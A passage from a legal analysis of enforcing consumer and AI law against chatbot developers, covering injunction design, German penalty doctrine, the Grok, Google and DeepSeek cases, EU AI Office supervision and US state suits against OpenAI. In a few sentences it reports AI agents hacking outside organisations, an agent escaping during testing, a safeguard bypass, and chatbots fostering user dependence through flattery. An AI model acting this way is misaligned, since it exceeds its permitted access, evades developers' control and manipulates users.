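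The Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap, but it does not cover purely financial loss or most companies that merely use an AI system. The withdrawn proposal would have helped a person who lost savings because a chatbot misstated a tax rule, but only if national negligence law allowed compensation for such a loss. The proposal would also have been added to the RAD's list of laws, so qualified entities could have brought these claims collectively. Its withdrawal matters for negligence claims over AI, but much less for injunctions, which do not require proof of fault.

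### Using AI to find breaches

An organisation that wins disclosure may receive more material than its staff can read. In *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, Micklitz and Sartor (2024) argue that the AI Act is too complex to enforce without AI tools. They suggest using such tools to test systems for errors and unfairness, search technical documentation and compare the findings with legal requirements. They want public institutions to support the development of these tools and make them available to private groups as well as authorities.

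The main example is Claudette, a system that looks for unfair clauses in contract terms and privacy policies. Its developers trained it on clauses that legal experts had labelled as fair, potentially unfair or unfair, and it then successfully classified clauses in new documents. An organisation could use a similar tool to choose which of several hundred companies to investigate first.

Claudette works well for the kind of case that consumer organisations already bring, but it reads public documents and cannot tell whether a company keeps its promises. Micklitz and Sartor acknowledge that supervising an AI system also requires checking what the system does, and that non-profits have no general access to providers' technical documentation. That documentation may also leave out practices of doubtful legality. Their article focuses on public authorities and leaves out collective actions, so it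 does not explain how a court should treat a breach found by AI.

The safest approach is to use AI to find possible breaches and people to confirm the ones that go before a judge. A model could simulate 50,000 conversations with a companion app and flag 200 that seem manipulative. Experts could then read those 200, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the model missed. The company would have to dispute the experts' reasoning, not just show that AI graders make mistakes.

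### Which burdens an injunction avoids

Compensation is harder to win, mainly because causation is hard to prove. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 daily users of a companion app and 10,000 similar people who don't use it. Within a year, 150 users and 100 non-users develop depression. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the app caused about 50 of the 150 cases. But nobody can tell which 50, so each affected user has a one-in-three chance of being among them. A court that asks whether the app more likely than not caused a particular person's depression would normally reject all 150 claims.

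Evidence from individual users can help prove that an app caused harm. A user's saved chats may show that the app discouraged treatment shortly before a crisis, and the GDPR entitles users to a copy of their personal data. In the vaccine case *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the Court of Justice allowed judges to infer a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. But judges would have to examine such evidence person by person, which defeats much of the purpose of a representative action.

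| What the claimant has to prove | Injunction under the RAD | Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive | Compensation for negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful behaviour or a defect | Yes | Yes, but a court may presume the defect | Yes |
| That the defendant is the responsible company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence or intent | No | No | Yes |
| Actual harm | No, although some duties require likely harm | Yes | Yes |
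| That the behaviour caused the harm | No | Yes, but a court may presume the link | Yes |
| Who suffered harm and how much they should receive | No | Yes | Yes |

Claimants who seek refunds avoid the difficulty of proving that a model harmed their health. For example, subscribers to an app that falsely advertised a licensed therapist would not have to show that the conversations made them ill.

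## What can a court order, and would it change the model?

A consumer organisation that proves its case still needs an order that the company can obey. A developer can make a dangerous answer much rarer but often cannot guarantee that its chatbot will never give it again, whereas a trader who withdraws a misleading brochure can be sure that the claim will not reappear.

### What a developer can change

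Models give false answers partly because of how developers train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both processes reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Later training may not remove the cause. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) cites research suggesting that this training mostly changes which answers a model tends to give and leaves its underlying knowledge largely unchanged. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that developers can reduce false answers but not eliminate them.

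A developer can respond to an order in six main ways. The speeds and reliability in the table are rough judgements, since both depend on the product.

| Change | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Weeks or months | Can reduce a whole class of bad answers, but rarely to zero |
| New standing instructions | Hours or days | The model usually follows them, but a long or unusual conversation can defeat them |
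| Filters on questions or answers | Days or weeks | Good for narrow topics, but they miss some rephrased questions and block some harmless ones |
| Warnings | Days | Can appear every time, but leave the answer as it is |
| Age limits | Days or months | Depends on how well the company checks ages; does nothing for adults |
| Withdrawing a feature | Hours | Stops the answers in the company's own service, along with the useful ones |

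*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, trained a filter against that method, and completed the worldwide relaunch on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational harms (such as the authority to order a stop) and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that courts could do more about harmful answers even with today's technology.

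### Three orders for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells people who take the blood thinner warfarin that they can safely add the painkiller ibuprofen. The combination can cause serious bleeding. Assume also that a court has found a breach of consumer law, which is the hardest step with medical answers. The organisation could ask for one of these orders:

- A ban on the output: *The defendant must not tell consumers who say they take warfarin that they can safely take ibuprofen, as happened in the conversations in Annex 1.*
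- A duty to test: *Every month, and before each update, the defendant must have independent pharmacists grade the chatbot's answers to 1,000 new questions about combining medicines. If more than five answers are dangerous, the defendant must switch off advice on this subject until the chatbot passes a new test.*
- A duty to warn or restrict: *The defendant must not offer advice on combining medicines unless each answer begins with a warning that it may be wrong and that the user should ask a doctor or pharmacist. It must not offer this advice to users under 16.*

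| Order | Who checks compliance? | What is a breach? | Does consumer law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the output | The organisation, by testing the chatbot again | One prohibited answer, although a German penalty also requires fault | Yes, this is the usual form of a German injunction |
| Duty to test | The pharmacists, who report to the organisation | A missed test, or leaving the feature on after a failed one | Doubtful in the EU, more likely in California |
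| Duty to warn or restrict | Anyone with an account; age checks need closer inspection | A missing warning, or advice to a user under 16 | Yes for the warning, if leaving it out misleads consumers; the age limit needs its own justification |

The ban is precise but narrow, so the company could comply with a filter for two drug names and leave the rest of the chatbot's medical advice unchanged. A cautious company might instead block every question about either drug, which would remove correct warnings along with false reassurance.

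The duty to test would change the model most, because a filter for one pair of drugs would not be enough to pass the test. The limit of five dangerous answers corresponds to an error rate of 0.5%. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would still pass a single test by chance about 7% of the time, but it would pass two in a row less than 1% of the time.

European courts would probably hesitate to make this order. The RAD mentions orders to stop a practice and corrective statements, but not testing programmes. German courts usually let the company decide how to comply. A judge may also be reluctant to sign an order that seems to permit five dangerous answers in every thousand. California's Unfair Competition Law is more flexible because it lets a court make the orders necessary to prevent an unlawful practice. In Europe, an organisation has a better chance of getting regular testing through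 a settlement.

The duty to warn is the easiest to enforce, but it only adds text to the screen and leaves the model unchanged. A warning makes sense for errors that nobody can predict, but it is a poor response to an error the company already knows about, because the company could keep giving the dangerous advice as long as it displayed the warning. The organisation should therefore ask for the ban on the known error and a warning for the rest.

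### How far a German injunction extends

A German injunction also covers conduct that is essentially similar to the original breach, so a company cannot escape it by changing a few words. German lawyers call this the "core theory". The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) explained its limits in a case about food photographs. A photographer had won an order against a recipe website over three pictures. When other pictures of his appeared there, he asked for a penalty and lost.

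The BGH (2014) held that an injunction covers variations that share the characteristic features of the breach, but only those the court examined in the original case. A penalty for breaching the injunction is a form of punishment, so a court may not later extend the injunction to conduct that was not considered in that case.

The ban on the warfarin advice would therefore cover the same advice in different words, or with a brand name in place of "ibuprofen". It might not cover naproxen, a similar painkiller with a similar risk, and it would almost certainly not cover advice to take sleeping pills with alcohol. A court might interpret a consumer injunction more generously than the order in the photograph case, where each photograph had its own copyright. The organisation would still be safer if it included several dangerous combinations in its original claim. It could not just ask the court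 to ban "dangerous medical advice", because a German order has to be specific enough for the company to know what it forbids.

The BGH (2018) has held that an order to refrain from something can also oblige a company to act. If a developer does nothing after losing a case, its chatbot will keep giving the prohibited answers, so the developer has to add a filter, retrain the model or switch the feature off.

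### Why a penalty requires fault

A court can grant an injunction without proof of fault, but needs that proof to penalise someone for breaking it. The Federal Constitutional Court, BVerfG (2024), confirmed this in a case about a rapper. A court had banned three lines of a song in which the rapper insulted a rival's family. At two concerts he sang one of the lines and held out the microphone for the audience to sing others. He also posted a video of one performance online.

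The court imposed a penalty of 65,000 euros on the rapper, the fifth against him over the same song. He complained that the audience's singing was not his fault. The BVerfG accepted that these penalties follow criminal-law principles and therefore require personal blame, but it declined to hear his case because he had not explained why encouraging the crowd was blameless. OLG München's *Ordnungsgeld wegen "Anstiftung" des Konzertpublikums zum Gesang* (2024), the appeal ruling he was challenging, held that other people's conduct can breach an order if it is attributable to the person bound by the order and that person is at fault.

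An AI company could make a more convincing version of the rapper's argument. If it had installed a filter, tested it thoroughly and corrected every failure it found, it might avoid a penalty for one dangerous answer in a million conversations. It probably could not avoid the penalty if it knew that the filter failed whenever users misspelled "warfarin". An absolute ban on an output would therefore work in practice much like a duty to take reasonable care. However, the court would decide what was reasonable only after a breach, whereas the company would know in advance what the duty to test required.

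A penalty also does not necessarily grow with the number of bad answers, because the BGH (2020) allows courts to combine repeated breaches into a single act. If one uncorrected fault caused a model to give 10,000 people the same bad advice, the company might pay one penalty instead of 10,000.

### Orders that protected someone's reputation

In *Campact v. xAI*, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction over a single chatbot answer on 23 September 2025, without a hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). On 6 August, Grok had replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that it said depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, and Grok claimed that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government.

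The court held that the claim violated Campact's right to protect its reputation. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but submitted nothing on the point. It made no difference that an AI had written the post. The court noted that Grok described its statements as fact-based, which would lead users to give them special weight. xAI had adopted the answers as its own by presenting them on Grok's account.

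xAI faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The court set the value in dispute at 10,000 euros, and the published decision does not say whether it is final. heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now ensure that Grok no longer makes the false claim about Campact's funding. The core theory supports that reading, but the order refers to one post on one public account. It does not require Grok to be accurate about anyone else, and a court would have to decide separately whether xAI also adopts what Grok tells a user in a private chat.

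The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews went further by treating a developer's inability to guarantee its model's behaviour as a reason to grant the order, which matters for every chatbot. By the time of the hearing, Google's system had replaced the false summaries, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse one of the publishers with a dubious company. Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition. The Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), disagreed because Google, like Aesthetify, had not signed a binding promise, and because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again.

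A consumer organisation could use this reasoning in the warfarin case, but it would need a different legal basis, because Campact and the publishers relied on the right to protect their own reputations.

### What DeepSeek promised in Italy

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law, and it has dealt with the general problem of false chatbot answers. In April 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent information. DeepSeek's existing notice was in English and said only that the content was "for reference only". The case was separate from the Italian data protection authority's order against the company.

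On 16 December 2025 the AGCM (2025) made four commitments binding:

- DeepSeek must show a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box and on the sign-up page, telling users always to check answers because they may be inaccurate.
- It must add another notice to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
- It must translate its terms of use into Italian.
- It must improve its models to reduce the number of false answers, by filtering its training data, training the models further and giving them access to current, authoritative sources.

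DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments, which have no end date, and 120 days to report to the AGCM. If it breaks them, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 10 million euros. For repeated breaches, the AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. In return for the commitments, the AGCM closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

DeepSeek's promise to improve its models is unusual because it concerns the answers themselves. But the decision contains no error rate, test questions or baseline. If DeepSeek reported next year that its models made fewer mistakes, the AGCM could not use the commitments to tell whether the improvement was large enough. The AGCM considered the notices sufficient by themselves and treated the promise as a welcome extra.

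The authority later closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (April 2026) reports better warnings from all three companies, but an investment in reducing false answers only from DeepSeek. Mistral's commitments refer to a recommendation that users consult professionals about matters such as health. These warnings resemble the duty to warn in the medication example. A consumer organisation that negotiates with a developer should ask for a measured starting point and a target, which the DeepSeek commitments lack.

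### When would the behaviour stop paying?

Courts can calculate a refund from a bill, but distress has no market price, so judges usually consider how severe it was and how long it lasted, and compare the case with earlier awards. For data protection claims, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone does not entitle someone to compensation, that the harm does not have to be serious, and that national rules determine the amount. In a later case it added that this compensation is not meant to punish the company.

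In the medication example, a person who suffered internal bleeding could receive a substantial sum, but someone who followed the advice and stayed well would normally receive nothing. If the advice rarely caused an injury, compensation would therefore cost the company little, even if the advice had put thousands of people at risk.

As an invented example, suppose the company keeps 10,000 German subscribers, each paying 200 euros a year, because the chatbot answers medication questions. The company then gains 2 million euros a year before costs. The table shows what it would take to exceed that gain.

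| Payment | Amount | Number needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| German penalty at the level the rapper paid | 65,000 euros | 31 penalties |
| Highest German penalty | 250,000 euros | 9 penalties |
| Daily penalty at the Dutch rate in the Grok case | 100,000 euros a day | 21 days |
| Compensation at the level suggested for a data leak | 100 euros a person | More than 20,000 people |

These figures assume that every breach leads to payment. If the organisation could detect and prove only a quarter of the breaches, the company would have to commit more than 32 before it expected to lose money at the highest German rate. German courts can raise the penalty for repeated breaches, and may order the detention of a company's managers. Even so, a company that gained 200 million euros from a practice could treat most of these sums as a business expense.

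Penalties are more likely to remove a dangerous mistake than a profitable design, because the company can correct the mistake without giving up much revenue. A filter for warfarin and ibuprofen is cheap and would drive away few subscribers, so even one penalty of 65,000 euros could make it worthwhile. But the company profits from emotional pressure to keep chatting, and would lose that profit by removing it.

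German law also lets a consumer association sue for the profit a company makes by breaking unfair competition law, intentionally or through gross negligence, at the expense of many customers. That profit goes to the federal budget, just as German penalties go to the state, so the association takes on the risk of a lawsuit but can't keep the proceeds. In the Netherlands, the claimant receives the penalties, which gives it a reason to keep checking whether the company complies.

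### Does an order in one country change the model everywhere?

A court's order and a company's response can cover different countries. In the Munich case, Google asked the judges to restrict the ban to Germany. The LG München I refused because EU countries recognise each other's judgments. That reasoning supports an effect across the EU but has little bearing on users in Brazil or Japan.

Another Munich judgment, in a copyright case, reached much further. On 31 July, LG München I (2026) forbade a company to copy certain songs in the United States to train a music-generating model. An order about training affects the model itself, wherever people use it. But a consumer organisation cannot assume that a court would treat medical advice the same way, and an American court might refuse to enforce a German order. German penalties are most effective against a company that has money or a subsidiary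 in the EU.

A company's technical response matters at least as much as the order's wording. Companies can usually estimate a user's country from their IP address, so they can add a warning or filter, or withdraw a feature, in just one country. DeepSeek, for example, promised to show its Italian terms to users with Italian IP addresses. Further training is harder to confine, because a company would have to run a separate version of the model for each country. If DeepSeek keeps its promise to reduce false answers, users outside Italy will probably benefit too.

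An order can also affect more people than intended if the company cannot tell which users it covers. The American order of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. A consumer injunction that applies to everyone in Germany is much easier to confine.

The German company in the medication example would therefore probably add a filter and a warning for German users only. The duty to test would give it a stronger reason to retrain the model and thereby improve the answers in other countries. None of the three orders would correct copies that people had already downloaded. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to use, so someone who runs an old copy on their own computer won't see the Italian notices or the improvements.

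## Do public regulators help or block consumer organisations?

Regulators can fine an AI developer far more than a consumer organisation can make it pay. If a developer has a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros, the European Commission can fine it up to 600 million euros for breaking the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. In Germany, the highest penalty for disobeying an injunction is 250,000 euros. A consumer organisation therefore benefits when a regulator acts on the same problem, but the regulator may delay the organisation's case, settle with the company or reach the opposite conclusion.

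### A regulator's finding as evidence

Article 15 of the RAD requires courts in every member state to let the parties use an authority's earlier finding of a breach as evidence in a claim for redress. The wording, in Better Regulation's *Article 15 Effects of final decisions* (2020), sets several conditions:

- The decision is final and concerns a breach that harms consumers' collective interests.
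- The new claim seeks redress from the same trader.
- It concerns the same practice.

The directive's preamble lets judges decide how much weight to give the finding. Suppose a Spanish authority finds that a companion app unlawfully pressed users to keep their subscriptions. A Portuguese organisation could use the decision to claim refunds from the app's maker, but Article 15 would not help it sue a rival with the same design. If the app's maker had since replaced its model, it could argue that the new model's messages were a different practice.

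Under the directive's definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)184*, a final decision must come from a court or authority "of a Member State". The Commission supervises the largest AI developers, but it is an EU institution, so Article 15 does not clearly cover its decisions. The omission may matter little in practice. The Court of Justice held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that national courts cannot declare an EU decision invalid, and few judges would ignore a detailed Commission finding.

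American courts sometimes stop a company from disputing what a regulator has already proved against it. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the financial regulator had proved in court that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court held that the company could not dispute this in the shareholders' own lawsuit. Many state courts follow a similar rule, so a final judgment for one state against an AI developer could help private claimants elsewhere.

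A settlement usually leaves consumer organisations with no finding of infringement to rely on. Italy's competition authority, for example, accepted DeepSeek's commitments without deciding whether the company had broken the law. An organisation that wants compensation later should therefore ask the regulator for a formal finding, even if a settlement would improve the product sooner.

### Courts that wait for regulators or consult them

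A judge may prefer to wait if a regulator is already investigating. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbid national courts from contradicting a Commission decision. Courts must also avoid conflict with a decision that the Commission is preparing, and can pause a case to do so. The AI Act has no such rule.

In *Nemzeti Adatvédelmi* (2023), the Court of Justice held that data protection law lets a person complain to an authority and sue the company at the same time. Neither route has priority, but member states must prevent contradictory results.

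Consumers can also lose their claims while an organisation waits for a regulator. The RAD stops the time limits while a representative action is pending, but not while a regulator investigates. After a four-year wait, some claims might have expired, unless national law allowed more time. It would be safer to sue first and then ask the court to pause the case.

Regulators can also advise a court. Two German data protection commissioners did so in the Snap case, and the District of Columbia's attorney general supported NACA against Gemini Trust Company. This help requires little from the organisation and gives the judge a view from someone with no stake in the claim. But a regulator's view can help the company instead. When Verbraucherzentrale NRW tried to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts, the court reached the same assessment as the Irish regulator, and the association lost.

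If an organisation complains to a regulator instead of suing, the regulator pays for the investigation but also decides when to end it. The authorities closed BEUC's complaint about TikTok, for example, without stopping personalised advertising to children.

### Who supervises AI developers in the EU?

Enforcement of the AI Act is split between the member states and the EU, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move more of the work to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises AI. The office's wider powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

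| What the complaint is about | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A chatbot whose provider also built the model, such as ChatGPT itself | The AI Office |
| AI built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines, such as Grok on X | The AI Office |
| A companion app that runs on another company's model | A national market surveillance authority |
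| A talking toy, even if its maker built the model | A national market surveillance authority |

Other regulators still enforce other laws against the same products. If a chatbot misuses personal data and misleads its subscribers, a data protection authority and a consumer authority can both act.

The AI Office can investigate a chatbot such as ChatGPT after a complaint from any person or organisation under Article 85. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool for this purpose. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that only companies that build on a model can complain about the duties that apply to the model. A consumer organisation that objects to ChatGPT should therefore complain about the chatbot.

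A consumer organisation could also persuade a national authority to refer the matter to the AI Office. An authority with good reasons to suspect a breach can ask the office to assess a chatbot that the office supervises. The office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. It must give this answer to the authority, not the organisation, but the deadline makes a referral harder to ignore than a complaint.

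National supervision started slowly. Member states should have told the Commission by August 2025 which authority would be their contact point. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by 高. Makers of small companion apps may therefore face less supervision than OpenAI does, even if their products put more pressure on users.

### What has the AI Office done so far?

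The Commission can demand documents and information from model providers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says the Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

It has used these powers cautiously:

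- **24 August 2026:** The AI Office sends model providers its first formal requests for information, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The subjects include cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.
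- **11 September:** A Commission spokesman says that it could recall AI models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- **14 October:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
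- **November:** The Commission asks both companies for more details, including how many incidents there were and what they changed afterwards, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or found a breach yet. Four months is a short time for a complex investigation, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Commission also has few specialists. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

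So far the Commission has asked mainly about security and control rather than how chatbots treat their users. This is a reasonable priority after a series of hacking incidents, but it means nobody at EU level has publicly taken up false medical answers or emotional pressure under the AI Act. That could change, as the Act's advisory forum, which includes businesses and civil society groups, discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for its work.

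In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other organisations urge EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. They also want the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves.

### Could a national court find a breach before the Commission does?

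activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the wording at issue. The Commission has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Articles 53 and 55. If a consumer organisation claimed in a German court that a developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk, the developer would argue that only the Commission may decide this.

The developer has several good arguments. A court that orders a company to comply with a duty is enforcing that duty in the ordinary sense of the word. The AI Office can evaluate a model with the help of independent scientists, whereas a judge would have to choose between the parties' experts. The Commission also intends to supervise companies that signed the code of practice mainly by checking whether they follow it, and companies could rely less on that approach if a judge demanded something different. Kluwer Copyright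 Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025) describes the duties in Article 53 as public law, which authorities normally enforce.

The organisation could reply that Article 88 only divides work between public authorities and that Article 110 contains no exception for the model duties. The second paragraph of Article 88 supports this reading because it lets national market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to act but doesn't mention courts.

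The DSA is a useful comparison because it gives the Commission exclusive powers, in almost the same words, over the additional duties of the largest platforms, including Article 38 on recommendations without profiling. The Bamberg court still examined whether a marketplace had broken Article 38. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom also brought a DSA case against Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice in place. Meta objected that such matters belonged with the Commission and regulators, not national courts.

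The Court of Justice has also allowed private claims under laws enforced mainly by public authorities. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it let a pharmacy's competitor sue over a breach of the GDPR, although the GDPR does not mention such lawsuits. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* notes that the GDPR's rules on remedies are far more detailed than the AI Act's. If those rules left room for other claims, the AI Act's shorter list of remedies probably does too.

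The organisation has the better argument on the text, but a ruling is unlikely to come quickly. A national judge could ask the Court of Justice what "exclusive" means, and each such referral in the Facebook App Center case caused a delay of about two years. A judge might also wait for the Commission if it was already examining the same model.

The outcome may also depend on which duty the organisation sues over. A judge can see without any testing that a provider has not published the training summary Article 53 requires, but the summary gives users little protection. Reducing the risk of mass manipulation matters much more to consumers, but a court would need internal documents and technical experts to decide whether a company had done so. An organisation could avoid the dispute over Article 88 by suing under Article 5 or consumer law, since neither is part of the chapter on models.

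### The CMA's power to fine companies

Until April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) needed a court order to stop a business from breaking consumer law. It can now decide itself that a business broke the law, order it to stop and require it to compensate customers. It can also fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. The CMA must first send the business its provisional findings and consider the reply, and the business can appeal to a court.

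Suppose an AI companion in the UK falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist. Which? would have to pay for a court case and might have to pay the company's legal costs if it lost. The CMA could demand the company's records, decide the case itself and order refunds in the same decision.

The CMA does not appear to have fined any company over an AI product yet. HSF Kramer describes AI agents as an area of focus for the regulator, which also uses AI agents to look for possible breaches across the economy. The CMA could therefore find a misleading chatbot before any consumer group complains, but a tool that searches websites may miss what a companion app tells a user after months of private conversation.

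### The American states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and usually enforces its consumer law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight share the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical.

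The states mainly allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was not, particularly for children. They say it assisted with suicide and violence, encouraged delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also say some models manipulate users into dependence through flattery and imitation of human emotion.

The lawsuits therefore use harmful outputs mainly as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. Arizona goes further. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, divides its case into five theories:

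1. OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store age ratings.
2. It hid design features that foster dependency, such as flattery and human-like behaviour.
3. It released a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
4. It offered a product that gives unlicensed, unverified and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
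5. It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

The fourth theory is the most important for claims about outputs, because it treats unreliable advice as an unfair practice even if no advertisement promised accuracy. It also avoids the difficulty under European law of linking a false medical answer to a transactional decision. Arizona still has to prove the practice is unfair, and OpenAI could point to its warnings, the benefits of good advice and the First Amendment.

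Other states add further claims. Arkansas relies on negligence, public nuisance and defective design as well as consumer law. Montana alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, and seeks higher penalties because older residents were among those harmed.

Zweifel-Keegan reports that the states want civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. A conditional halt is easier to justify than the unconditional freeze that four non-profits requested in San Francisco, because OpenAI could end it by complying. But a state judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

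Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In September it asked the court to bar the company from developing new models, Reuters reported. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the case to give other claimants a model and show lawmakers which problems they might regulate, whether or not Florida wins. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

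OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press report, also cites the company's figure that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. An average is weak evidence about the small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours, and they are the most likely to become dependent.

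No court appears to have ruled on the states' claims yet. The states' best precedent is Meta's August 2026 settlement, which ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and to add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. No consumer organisation has recovered close to that amount in a case against a technology company.

### Which powers do consumer organisations lack?

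| Power | EU AI Office | CMA | US state attorney general | Consumer organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents before a lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely; it normally needs a court order |
| Get access to the AI system | Yes, including explanations of how it works | Through demands for information | Through document demands or during a lawsuit | Can test the public version |
| Impose a financial penalty | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches and 7% for banned practices | Yes, up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Must ask a court | No; a court can penalise a breach of an order |
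| Stop a practice | Yes | Yes | Must ask a court | Must ask a court |

The power to demand documents may matter most, since outsiders can't see a company's internal test results. The FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing and privacy policies as well as security incidents. An American consumer group usually has to wait for discovery to get similar documents.

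An attorney general is also not bound by the standing rules for private groups or, normally, by users' arbitration agreements. A state can seek penalties without proving how much each victim lost. Iowa's law allows up to $40,000 per violation. If a court counted 10,000 misled families as separate violations, the maximum would be $400 million, although judges have discretion over how to count violations and how much to impose.

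Consumer organisations will not automatically see what regulators collect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* lets the AI Office use the information it gathers about the chatbots it supervises only for "the purpose of this Regulation", so the office could probably not give a company's test results to an organisation for a claim under consumer law. The office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, but can leave out confidential details. A trial in an American state court may reveal more, because documents that the parties show to a jury usually become public.

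### Do private cases fill gaps or fragment the law?

People who favour private enforcement argue that regulators are too slow, too short of staff or too exposed to politics to deal with every harmful product. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked another platform. A regulator that learns of a major incident this way is unlikely to notice every companion app that falsely claims to have qualifications.

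The Grok case in the Netherlands is good evidence for this view. On 26 March 2026, Offlimits won its order against the undressing of real people in images. The EU later amended Article 5 of the AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images, but the ban has applied only since 2 December. By then, Offlimits, a small foundation, had used older laws to obtain protection for Dutch residents.

Politics can also affect which companies a regulator pursues. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. This does not make their claims wrong, and Arizona's Democratic attorney general brought much the same case. But most attorneys general are elected, and a successor could settle cheaply or choose other priorities. A consumer organisation can continue a case after an election if it has the money.

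Critics reply that many separate lawsuits produce conflicting rules for the same model. The Grok case supports this argument too. Under the new ban in Article 5, a company that does not intend its system to make such images can offer it if "reasonable and adequate" safeguards reliably prevent them. The Dutch order simply forbids xAI to generate the images. If a rare image got past good safeguards, xAI might comply with the AI Act and still owe a penalty in the Netherlands.

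A court also considers only the problem the parties bring to it, and may not learn which useful answers its order would block. A regulator can test the whole product and adjust its demands. Relatedly, OpenAI calls for rules that cover the entire industry and "not just one company".

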